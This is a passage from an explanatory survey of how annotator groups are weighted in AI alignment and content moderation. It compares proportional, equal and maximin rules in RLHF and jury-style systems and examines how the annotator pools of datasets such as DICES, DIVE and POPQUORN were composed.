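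Jury learning also puts annotators' privacy at risk. To fill a seat by sexual orientation, a developer has to store people's sexual orientation, and the researchers describe balancing privacy and accountability as an open problem. Leaving out the sensitive questions only partly solves this, because other answers can reveal the same information. Jaggi and colleagues correctly predicted race for 47 per cent of annotators and gender for 63 per cent from their survey answers about topics such as the websites they used and their views on technology.

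*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also predicts how individuals would vote, but leaves the decision to people. When members of a moderation team are likely to disagree about a case, the system recommends that several of them review it. In a simulation on the same toxicity ratings, sending just over 30 per cent of cases to panels of up to three people made decisions nearly as consistent as sending every case. On a smaller and more realistic set of comments, which crowdworkers judged by an actual Reddit rule against rudeness, reaching that level required sending about 60 per cent of cases to panels.

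This removes the worry about simulated jurors but gives the moderators more work. It also does not help a minority that the rest of the team outvotes. Koshy and colleagues counted a decision as consistent when it matched the majority of all the raters, and their most effective method called for a panel when the first moderator disagreed with the predicted majority. Any moderator on the team can join a Venire panel and no seats are reserved, so the panel's composition depends on who moderates the community and who votes.

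## Language models trained or combined under different group weights

A platform that uses jury learning can choose new group weights for every comment, but a chatbot developer usually fixes them once, by training the model on people's judgments, and may never write them down. Several research teams have trained or combined language models under explicit weighting rules, so we can compare the rules' effects.

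### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called a reward model, scores a chatbot's answers during training. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which annotators pick the better of two answers and the developer fits the reward model to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

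The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which *r* is an answer's reward:

probability that A beats B = e^*r*(A) ÷ (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The gap between two rewards is therefore the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose one group supplies 90 per cent of the comparisons and prefers A to B 80 per cent of the time, while another group supplies the rest and prefers A only 10 per cent of the time. In the pooled data, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73 per cent of comparisons, so its reward is 0.99 higher than B's. With the smaller group's data alone, A's reward would be 2.2 lower than B's. A single reward model does not use information about who made each choice, so it ranks A above B for everybody.

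In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the reward model learns from the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to another. A group's weight is therefore its share of the comparisons, which may differ greatly from its share of any population. Quality control can lower that share if it screens out members of a small group as careless. Coyne points out that checking annotators against one another makes sense when there is a correct answer, but not when the developer wants to know what a population prefers.

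Training can also eliminate an answer that almost half the annotators prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. If the developer maximises reward with no penalty for drift from the original model, the model always gives the slightly more popular answer. The effect is milder in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which proves, for a simplified model of preferences, that pooled training affects people's welfare just as if the developer followed the choice of a randomly drawn annotator on each question. The results differ because the second paper assumes that the model chooses between answers with the probabilities the rewards imply, instead of always picking the one with the higher reward. A real chatbot probably falls somewhere between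 these two behaviours.

Even then, a small group with a lot at stake can lose more than its size alone would explain. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 per cent of users slightly prefer an option and 30 per cent strongly oppose it. If the supporters value it at 1 point and the opponents at −10, the average is −2.3. The supporters, who are nearly indifferent, pick it 73 per cent of the time, and the opponents almost never do. The option still wins 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

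### Three rules and three answers

A developer who knows how satisfied each group would be with each possible answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, can score the answers under one of three rules and choose the answer with the highest score. Proportional and equal weighting work as they did for comments. An answer's proportional score is the sum of *p* × *s* over the groups, where *p* is a group's share of the population and *s* is its average satisfaction. Its equal score is the average of *s* over the groups. The third rule, maximin, scores an answer by the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …).

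With groups of 90 and 10 per cent and three possible answers, each rule picks a different one.

| Answer | Large group | Small group | Proportional score | Equal score | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.55 |

Proportional weighting selects X, equal weighting selects Y and maximin selects Z. As the covariance rule predicts, proportional and equal weighting differ most on X, where satisfaction rises most steeply with group size.

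Equal weighting and maximin are different rules, although people call both egalitarian. Equal weighting lets one group's gain offset another's loss. If a fourth answer scored 1 for the large group and 0.25 for the small one, equal weighting would rank it above Y, although the small group would be only half as satisfied. Maximin would still select Z. Maximin does not favour small groups as such. The large group is worse off under Z, so maximin would allow a loss for the small group if that helped the large one and left neither below 0.55.

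Maximin can also give a small group more than equal weight. X has the highest weighted average when the small group's weight is below one-third, Y when it is between one-third and 60 per cent, and Z when it is above 60 per cent. A developer who chooses Z is in effect giving the small group, a tenth of the population, more than 60 per cent of the weight.

A chatbot can vary its answers. If it gave Y a fifth of the time and Z otherwise, both groups would have an average satisfaction of 0.58, which is better for the worst-off group than always giving Z. *MPO* (2025), which proposes another way to combine groups' preferences, explains that the maximin solution is the best weighted average under the least favourable weights. Here those weights are 40 per cent for the large group and 60 per cent for the small one, and no answer scores above 0.58 under them.

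### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues built the first well-known version of maximin for language models. Their method does not require data on who belongs to which group. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the language model to raise that group's reward.

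In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict was easy to settle because the two preferences are compatible. X, Y and Z are harder because whatever pleases one group makes the other worse off.

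In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposing tastes. The researchers varied the number of annotators in each group and measured how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column of the table is a recalculation that weights the groups by their numbers in the training data.

| Ratio of groups | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
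|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

At a ratio of two to one, the reward model predicted the smaller group's choices no better than guessing, and at ten to one it did worse than guessing. The unweighted average of the two groups' accuracies, which Chakraborty and colleagues report as total accuracy, falls steadily as the imbalance grows. The average weighted by group size is about the same at ten to one as at one to one, so a developer who tested the model on a proportional sample would see no decline.

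The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a small language model by current standards, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. In three pairs of groups, the maximin model won between 55.6 and 60 per cent of comparisons judged by the smaller group's tastes. A model with a single reward trained on ten-to-one data won 45 or 46 per cent. However, the maximin model had learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fair comparison is with the single-reward model trained on one-to-one data. The maximin model's win rate was two to eight percentage points higher than that model's for the same group, and one or two points higher for the other group. There were only 50 test prompts, so two points is about one prompt. Most of the improvement over the ten-to-one model could have come from balancing the data.

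#### When there is little data from the small group

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review test with smaller minorities. Under maximin, the two groups fared similarly only once the minority reached about 20 per cent. Maximin can give a tiny group all the weight in a training round, but it has to learn the group's preferences from that group's own comparisons. With few comparisons, it trains the model on an inaccurate estimate of those preferences.

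Their alternative learns a set of features from everybody's comparisons and uses each group's data only to decide how much each feature matters to that group. In another film review test, with a minority of 1 per cent, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the minority's true preferences. On mathematics problems with a minority of 5 per cent, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.29, but with minorities of 15 and 20 per cent the original maximin method did slightly better. The researchers designed the simulated groups to share some tastes; in the mathematics test, for example, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 per cent. A small group with little in common with the rest would presumably benefit less from everybody else's data. Collecting more comparisons from that group's own members is the safer remedy, just as oversampling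 is for a panel.

#### A minimum for everyone

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a less drastic option than maximin. The developer maximises average welfare under its chosen weights, but nobody's welfare may fall below a set floor. They prove that this is equivalent to adding weight only for people who would otherwise fall below it. Maximin is the special case in which the floor is as high as possible. In the example above, proportional weighting with a floor of 0.5 chooses Y, as equal weighting does.

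They tested the idea on 2,387 annotators' choices between chatbot answers, using a statistical estimate of each person's preferences. Without a floor, both maximising average welfare and pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Floors removed these losses, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose, mostly because satisfying a few people's preferences left everyone else worse off. These floors protected individuals. The same theory allows a floor for each social group, but a group's average can meet the floor while some members do badly.

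### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues aim for proportionality in a different sense. They want the model to vary its answers so that each appears roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer, so groups need not match demographic categories. In the example with X, Y and Z, the large group likes X best and the small group likes Z best, so the model would give X 90 per cent of the time and Z 10 per cent.

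Proportional answers help the small group surprisingly little. Its satisfaction rises from 0.10 to 0.15, while the large group's falls from 0.90 to 0.865. The model's answers do not depend on who is asking, so nine out of ten people who get Z belong to the group that wanted X. Proportional answers may suit a service that people use often and that ought to show a range of opinions, but they make less sense for a single decision, such as whether to remove a post.

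Kim and colleagues set four requirements, which they call axioms:

- Monotonicity: an answer that moves up in people's rankings does not become less likely.
- Pareto efficiency: if everybody prefers one answer to another, the model favours it.
- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each group's favourite is at least some fraction, α, of the group's population share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences cannot push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size.

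If the developer knew each person's favourite answer, it could meet all four requirements perfectly by choosing a person at random each time and giving their favourite. But developers usually collect comparisons between two answers, and different populations can produce the same comparisons.

The researchers therefore calculate an upper limit on the size of each group. People whose favourite is A choose A in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed A's worst result against any other answer. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 rank the answers A, B, C, 30 rank them B, A, C, and ten rank them C, B, A. A's worst result is 60 per cent, against B. B's is 40 per cent, against A, and C's is 10 per cent. The method divides each limit by the sum of all three, 110, which gives A, B and C probabilities of about 55, 36 and 9 per cent. The true shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. B's probability is too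 high because the ten people who like C best also prefer B to A, and a comparison of A with B does not distinguish them from people who like B best.

With two answers, the method recovers the groups' shares exactly. Kim and colleagues prove that with more than two, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional probability, where M is the number of answers. With 20 answers, that limit is a tenth. The guarantee against manipulation is also loose, since in the worst case a group with a 10 per cent share could raise its favourite answer's probability to 55 per cent.

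#### The majority's winner

A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives every other answer zero probability, so it cannot also give each group a proportional chance. Kim and colleagues add a setting that gradually shifts the rule from proportional answers to the Condorcet winner.

The new method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Ordinary RLHF chose films that people preferred to a random film 77.8 per cent of the time, but it gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being chosen. At its most proportional setting, the new method's figure was 59.9 per cent, and every group's favourite got at least 49 per cent of its proportional probability. That is a large loss by a measure that counts every person once, and it achieves only about half of the proportionality the method is designed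 for.

The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, to answer questions about favourite colours on behalf of 1,000 simulated people. Even at the most proportional setting, at least one group's favourite colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have. They also tested ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating the annotators. Compared with a standard method, proportionality improved for groups with different tastes in style (α rose from 0.38 to 0.50) but hardly changed for groups that wanted different levels of expertise (0.13 to 0.14). They call these findings initial evidence.

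### A different answer for each group

Much of the conflict disappears if the system knows who is asking, because it could then give each group its favourite, X for the large group and Z for the small one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should go further and adapt to individuals, because there is no principled way to aggregate preferences. But it also calls for personalised systems to be "bounded enough to preserve universal standards", and somebody still has to choose one set of those standards for everyone.

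Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that gives each group its own guarantee, even when people belong to several groups. They compare each group's welfare with what it would get from the fixed mix of answers that is best for that group. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of this benchmark under the new method, and about 78 per cent when a standard method gave everyone the same mix. The ratios of benchmark to actual welfare were 1.08 and 1.28.

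A developer that draws users at random still needs ten times as many comparisons to give a group that makes up 1 per cent of users the same guarantee as one that makes up 10 per cent. Personalisation does not help when a decision affects everybody. A platform could hide a post from some users and show it to others, but the people the post attacks may care most about what others see.

### Estimating what a country thinks

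In September 2026 Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, compared group weights for a different purpose. They used language models to estimate how a country's people would answer a survey question, without training the models on any survey answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model picks the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and it can add education, religion and ethnicity.
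2. The system forms every combination of these traits, such as Christian men of working age with a university education, and estimates each group's population share from public statistics. It then drops implausible combinations, which leaves an average of 32 groups per question and country.
3. A model writes a few different perspectives for each group and predicts how a person with each perspective would answer. The system averages these predictions within the group.
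4. The system combines the groups' predictions into one for the whole country.

Wu and colleagues tried three rules for the last step, which combines the groups' predicted answers. The weighted rule weights each group in proportion to its estimated share, and the equal rule gives every group the same weight. The inverse-weighted rule gives each group a weight of (1 − *w*) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *w* is the group's estimated share and *n* is the number of groups.

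The inverse rule would swap the weights of two groups that make up 90 and 10 per cent of the population, but with many groups it hardly differs from equal weighting. For a question put to Belgians, the system formed 29 groups, the largest with 11.7 per cent of the population and the smallest with 0.016 per cent. Equal weighting gives each group 3.4 per cent of the total weight, while inverse weighting gives the largest 3.2 per cent and the smallest 3.6 per cent.

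The researchers tested the rules on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of real survey results with 28,763 country-question pairs. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between predicted and actual answers, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.83 when they do not overlap. The table includes Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities.

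| Model | Modular Pluralism | Weighted | Equal | Inverse-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.3292 | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.3366 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3551 | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3369 | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weighting came closest with all four models. The differences were small, though larger than the variation between repeated runs. For Qwen3-14B, switching from population weights to equal weights reduced the distance by 0.0078, about an eighth of the total improvement over Modular Pluralism. On a subset of health and environment questions, equal weighting was again best for three models, and the rules were practically tied for Mistral-7B.

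Disagreement within groups mattered far more than the groups' weights. Giving each group only one perspective raised the distance for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.21 to 0.31 on the questions for which the researchers could also check groups' real answers.

#### Why equal weights came closer

The result looks odd because a national survey result weights each group by its share of the population. If the system knew every group's true answers and true share, population weights would reproduce the national result exactly, and equal weights usually would not.

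Equal weights can give an estimate closer to the national figure than proportional weights do only because the model's predictions are wrong. Suppose 40 per cent of a group with 90 per cent of the population would answer yes, as would 80 per cent of a group with the other 10 per cent. The national figure is 44 per cent. If a model predicts the small group correctly but predicts 20 per cent for the large group, the proportional estimate is 26 per cent and the equal estimate is 50 per cent, which is much closer. If the model instead predicted both groups correctly, the proportional estimate would be 44 per cent and the equal estimate 60 per cent, although neither group's opinions or moral standing would have changed.

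Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, since their predictions were worse for groups with more weight. The evidence for this explanation is weak. They checked it with only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the correlation between weight and error ranged from −0.006 to 0.137, depending on the type of country and the set of questions. They also measured each group's error as the distance between its predicted answers and the whole country's answers, so a group that disagrees with the rest of the country would count as badly predicted even if the model predicted its answers perfectly.

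Averaging may also explain part of the result. Unequal weights make an average of predictions less precise, just as they do with annotators. If the errors are independent and of similar size, averaging the 29 predictions in the Belgian example with population weights reduces error only about as much as averaging 16 with equal weights. The population weights are also rough, because the system multiplies the shares of traits such as religion and education as if those traits were unrelated.

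None of this supports giving groups an equal say. Equal weights here can serve as a correction for a flawed model, so even someone who believes that each person should count the same could sensibly use them. Someone who believes that each group should count the same would want the average of the groups' true answers rather than a match to the national result. Wu and colleagues also warn that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

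### What experiments can settle

Once a developer has chosen the groups, the target and a measure of success, experiments can show whether a method does what its rule requires, how many comparisons a small group must supply, how much the other groups lose, and whether the choice of rule changes anything. In the data Wojtowicz and colleagues used on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. Group weights matter less there than for chatbot answers, where people wanted opposite things.

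The measure of success often favours one rule. A win rate that counts every person once favours proportional weighting, while the score of the worst-off group favours maximin, so it is unsurprising when a method does best on the measure it was designed to maximise.

Maximin also assumes that one group's satisfaction can be compared with another's. Suppose members of the small group are more generous and rate everything 0.3 higher, so their scores for X, Y and Z become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Proportional and equal weighting still choose X and Y, because every answer has gained the same amount. Maximin now chooses Y instead of Z, even though the small group would make the same choices between answers as before. As Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge, comparisons determine a group's rewards only up to a constant, so the researcher must add an assumption to determine which group is worst off.

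A language model can also choose the rule itself. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) asked three models for recommendations for groups with conflicting preferences, without telling them how to weigh those preferences. Across 600 cases, GPT's recommendations fitted one particular rule 79 per cent of the time, Claude's 53 per cent and Qwen's 81 per cent. In a second experiment, the figures were 58, 41 and 86 per cent. If developers don't specify a rule, it may therefore change when they switch models or give the same model a different kind of decision.

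## How annotator pools are actually composed

Developers also often recruit annotators without stating a rule for how much each group should count. Anyone who later wants to know how much each group did count has to rely on the dataset's records, but more than half of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed include no annotator demographics. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites an older review of 63 abusive language datasets, only 12 of which came with detailed information about annotators.

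The omission matters more for some datasets than for others. Wang and colleagues consider a small, hand-picked pool suitable for applying fixed guidelines, and a more varied one suitable for capturing different opinions. But 23 of the 135 datasets have no reported definition of hate speech, so their annotators may have relied mostly on their own judgment.

Recruitment rules can be compared across five datasets with better records. The only rule that *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) states for the Social Bias Inference Corpus is that workers had to be in the United States or Canada. Pei and Jurgens recruited a sample for POPQUORN that matches the US population in sex, age and race. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) aimed for groups of equal size. Suvarna and colleagues reserved half the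 labels on each ModelCitizens post for members of the group it mentions.

| Dataset | Researchers | Items | Annotators | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Sap and colleagues | 44,671 social media posts | Crowdworkers, 82% White | 3 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness task | Pei and Jurgens | 1,500 Reddit comments | 262, in proportion to the population | 8.7 on average |
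| DICES-350 | Aroyo and colleagues | 350 conversations with a chatbot | 104, from a plan for 12 equal groups | 104 |
| DIVE | Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts | 637, in 30 nearly equal groups | About 32 |
| ModelCitizens | Suvarna and colleagues | 6,822 posts, many with added context | 828, with half the labels from the group mentioned | 6 |

### Pools without a rule

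Sap and colleagues showed each post to three workers and asked, among other things, whether it could be offensive to anyone. The workers were 82 per cent White and 4 per cent each Black, Hispanic and Asian. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) reports that 89 per cent of the workers for Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral rules, were White. The implicit jury in the jury learning experiment was 74 per cent White.

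With only three labels per post, a small group affects the results even less than its share of the pool suggests. If Black workers supplied 4 per cent of the labels and posts went to workers at random, 88 per cent of posts had no Black annotator and about one in 200 had a majority of Black annotators. Raising their share of the pool to 13 per cent, roughly their share of the US population, would still leave about two-thirds of posts without a Black annotator.

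The wording of the question may have reduced the problem. Workers judged whether a post could offend anyone, so a White worker who personally saw nothing wrong with a post about Black people could still mark it as offensive, but only if they knew what other people find offensive. Workers agreed on offensiveness 76 per cent of the time, which is fairly high for this kind of task, but people with similar backgrounds may agree because they miss the same things.

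### A sample of the population

Pei and Jurgens recruited their annotators through Prolific, a site that supplies people for online studies. Each person rated 50 comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). After adjustment for gender, age and education, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators did, while White annotators rated them 0.10 points lower than Asian annotators and Hispanic annotators 0.41 points lower. Men and women did not differ significantly. Age mattered about as much as race, since people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults.

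A proportional pool of 262 annotators contains too few members of the smallest groups to study them. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have two or three members in the pool, and more than nine in ten comments would have no rating from any of them. Pei and Jurgens dropped the rarest categories from their analysis, and their results cover only four racial groups.

POPQUORN kept non-binary annotators, who rated comments 0.24 points lower than men did. The much larger survey by Kumar and colleagues found that LGBTQ people were more likely than others to call a comment toxic. Non-binary and LGBTQ are not the same category, but the contrast is a reason for caution, because a few individuals could produce the POPQUORN result. Its statistical model adjusts for differences between comments but not between annotators, so it treats one person's 50 ratings almost as if they came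 from 50 people. This exaggerates the certainty of the results, especially for small groups.

Small numbers can also make a group's opinions seem more unusual than they are, which may have affected a result from Pei and Jurgens. They compared the average rating from each racial group with the scores in Ruddit, the older dataset their comments came from. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They infer that the original annotators were probably White.

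Much of this gap can be explained more simply by the number of raters from each group. A typical comment probably had about six White raters and no more than one or two from each smaller group, and an average of six ratings has much less random error than a single rating. The overall correlation with the old scores was 0.67, and agreement among annotators was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With these figures, the standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts a correlation of about 0.64 for six ratings, 0.51 for two and 0.41 for one, even if every group held the same opinions. A pool with equal numbers from each group would have avoided this difference in precision.

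### Equal places, for the groups on the list

Aroyo and colleagues planned a pool of 120 Americans for DICES-350, with ten people from each combination of three age groups and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White). Every annotator judged the chatbot's last reply in each of the 350 conversations. The researchers recruited 123 people and then removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

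The 104 remaining annotators were split unevenly by age and race. Nearly half (49) belonged to Generation Z, and the racial groups ranged in size from 25 White annotators to 13 multiracial annotators, a category the plan did not include. The quality checks also changed the balance, since 14 of the 19 people removed were men and none were Latino.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with an earlier batch. They report treating an unusually high rate of disagreement with other annotators as one sign of possible poor work. They inspected a suspected annotator's answers by hand before removing anyone, a sensible precaution against losing careful annotators with minority opinions.

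Rastogi and colleagues came closer to equal groups in DIVE. They combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 combinations. After attention checks, 637 people remained, about 21 per combination and 127 per ethnic group. In a proportional pool of the same size, a group with 1 per cent of the population would have about six members, or one for each combination of age and gender.

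However, an equal pool balances only the groups its designers choose to include. Rastogi and colleagues used two genders because they needed the same number of people in every demographic combination and had to recruit them all on Prolific. This excluded non-binary people, a few of whom would probably have been in a proportional pool of the same size. The pool also had no category for Indigenous or Middle Eastern people.

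The supply of annotators limited ModelCitizens too. Its posts are machine-written statements from Toxigen about 13 groups vulnerable to online hate. Suvarna and colleagues kept the eight groups that were most likely to face abuse in North America and had enough members on Prolific. ModelCitizens was intended to give targeted people a say, but this selection may have left out those who were hardest to recruit.

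Even when a group provides half the labels, the annotators drawn from it may not be representative of the group. In ModelCitizens, 90 per cent of the Jewish annotators were men and 97 per cent of the Black annotators were Christian. The Jewish label on a post is therefore mostly the opinion of Jewish men. DIVE avoids this for gender, age and ethnicity by filling every combination separately, but each further trait would multiply the number of combinations, so adding four religious categories would turn 30 groups into 120.

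### Ten Indigenous annotators

Homan and colleagues studied 252 annotators from the United States and India, ten of whom identified as Indigenous. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had used this category to predict annotators' ratings. To protect the ten people's privacy, they combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans into one category, and they acknowledge that this hides large differences in language and culture. The summary table in the DICES paper covers the same 1,340 conversations as the study but has no Indigenous column.

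Homan and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between annotators and between conversations. Among Indigenous women of average age and education, the estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe was 20 per cent if experts had rated it benign and 53 per cent if they had rated it extremely harmful. For White women, the two estimates differed by only 11 percentage points. The model gives a 99 per cent probability that Indigenous annotators react more strongly to severity than White annotators do, but only a 23 per cent probability that this difference is large.

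The model also estimates, with much less certainty, that Indigenous annotators with a high school education or less were 3.12 times as likely as White annotators to call a conversation unsafe. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could be slightly less likely or many times more likely. Only some of the ten Indigenous annotators had this level of education, so the estimate may depend on two or three people.

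The annotators in this study rated about 400 conversations each on average, which provides a good deal of evidence about how the ten Indigenous annotators judge chatbots. It provides much less evidence about Indigenous people in general, because 400 ratings from one person still reflect one person's opinions. The results are a good reason to recruit more Indigenous annotators and see whether the pattern holds, but a poor basis for setting the group's weight. If the study's eight racial categories had equal weights, each of the ten Indigenous annotators would count for almost five times as much as each of the 48 White ones.

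### How far apart the groups are

These choices can affect the labels because some groups judge differently. In DIVE, a Black annotator gave a higher harm score than a White one with probability 0.57. The usual calculation counts a tie as half, so 0.5 means no difference. Women gave higher scores than men with probability 0.55. Between Generation Z and people over 43, the figure was 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

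These figures are for how harmful the annotators personally found an image. When Rastogi and colleagues asked how harmful other people would find it, the difference between Black and White annotators shrank to 0.53, and the difference between women and men to 0.52. Suvarna and colleagues added context by having a language model generate a conversation around each post. This reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it on posts about the other groups. A developer's task design can therefore make group weights more or less important.

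A probability of 0.57 reflects a small difference, equal to a quarter of a standard deviation if scores follow bell curves with the same spread. If 40 per cent of White annotators called an image harmful, about 50 per cent of Black annotators would. In a population of only these two groups, with Black people making up 13 per cent, switching from proportional to equal weights would raise the image's score by just under four points. This would change the label only if the score was within four points of the threshold.

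Particular items can divide groups much more sharply. In one DICES conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied with enthusiasm. Homan and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the 23 Black annotators called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White ones. Of all 104 annotators, 61 (59 per cent) called it unsafe. If White annotators had 60 per cent of the weight and Black annotators 13 per cent, roughly their groups' shares of the US population, the figure would be about 48 per cent, no longer a majority. The groups are so small that this estimate could easily be six points too high or too low, but it shows how the verdict on a real conversation can depend on how annotators are recruited.

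Rastogi and colleagues used simulations to count images that one group of annotators found unsafe and the others found safe. They repeatedly drew five ratings from the group and five from everybody else. Among 450 images that raised concerns about bias, they found 24 to 28 such images, or about 6 per cent, for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black groups.

That figure compares a panel drawn entirely from one group with a panel that excludes that group, so changing from proportional to equal seats would probably affect fewer images. The researchers also favoured images that trained reviewers disagreed about, and a platform's ordinary content would be less divisive. However, they counted only images on which the two panels differed in at least half of the simulations, which left out many closer cases.

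#### How much disagreement is chance?

Raw counts of disagreement can overstate the differences between groups. The 27.5 per cent disagreement between members and outsiders in ModelCitizens comes from panels of only three annotators on each side. Two panels of three from the same group would also disagree sometimes.

About 40 per cent of the posts were toxic, and agreement among annotators averaged 0.36. A rough estimate from these published figures is that two individual annotators would give different labels on about 31 per cent of posts, and two majorities of three on roughly 23 per cent, even if group membership made no difference. The second figure depends on how opinions vary from post to post. Membership has some effect, since members' and outsiders' ratings differ in a consistent direction for several groups, but it may account for only a few of the 27.5 points.

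#### Combinations of traits

People who share a combination of traits sometimes have more distinctive opinions than people who share only one. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black annotators as a whole scored 1.12, Black millennials 1.30 and Black members of Generation Z 1.39. These were the only three of the 41 groups and combinations whose results remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

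Even in these groups, people often disagreed. Agreement across the whole pool was 0.24. If young Black annotators agreed with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with one another would be only 0.33. The East Asian and Latino Generation X groups both scored 0.83, meaning that their members agreed slightly more with outsiders than with their own group. On this evidence, including someone from either group would not add a viewpoint that the group shares.

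Homan and colleagues also found effects of race and gender combined: South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A single "Asian" category, like the one in the plan for DICES-350, would average these differences away.

### How well demographics predict a rating

Attempts to predict ratings provide evidence that demographics matter less. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race once they held other traits constant, except in a mixed category of seven people. Race, gender, age, education and the batch of conversations together accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 30 per cent when race was allowed to interact with the other factors. The batch made the largest difference, so demographics alone explain less of the variation than either figure.

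This seems to contradict the clear racial differences in POPQUORN, but the two studies used different tasks and different statistics. Homan and colleagues allowed for some individuals being stricter than others, so a few strict people are less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. Their caution about race is therefore more convincing than the very small error margins in POPQUORN.

Wan and colleagues trained a language model to predict how much a post's annotators would disagree. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, it scored 66.0 out of 100 from the text alone. Adding the demographics of all three annotators did not improve the score (65.4), but adding one annotator's at a time raised it to 85.6. The researchers conclude that demographic information helps predict disagreement.

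The second result is hard to interpret. Describing annotators one at a time meant each post appeared three times in the data, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have helped the model. On Social Chemistry 101, neither version scored higher than the text alone, although describing people one at a time did reduce the average size of the errors. Both datasets also have overwhelmingly White pools, so they are poor tests of whether race predicts anything. Earlier tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which random groups worked about as well as real ones, are stronger evidence that demographics do little to help predict individual ratings.

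Group differences can still change a panel's verdict. If DIVE had equal numbers of Black and White annotators, the difference between the two groups would explain only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their scores, which makes it almost useless for predicting one person's view. But the same difference would raise the share who call an image harmful from 40 to 50 per cent. This matters in a large panel because individual differences largely cancel out and group differences do not. In a panel of three, individual differences usually matter more.

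### What majority vote erases

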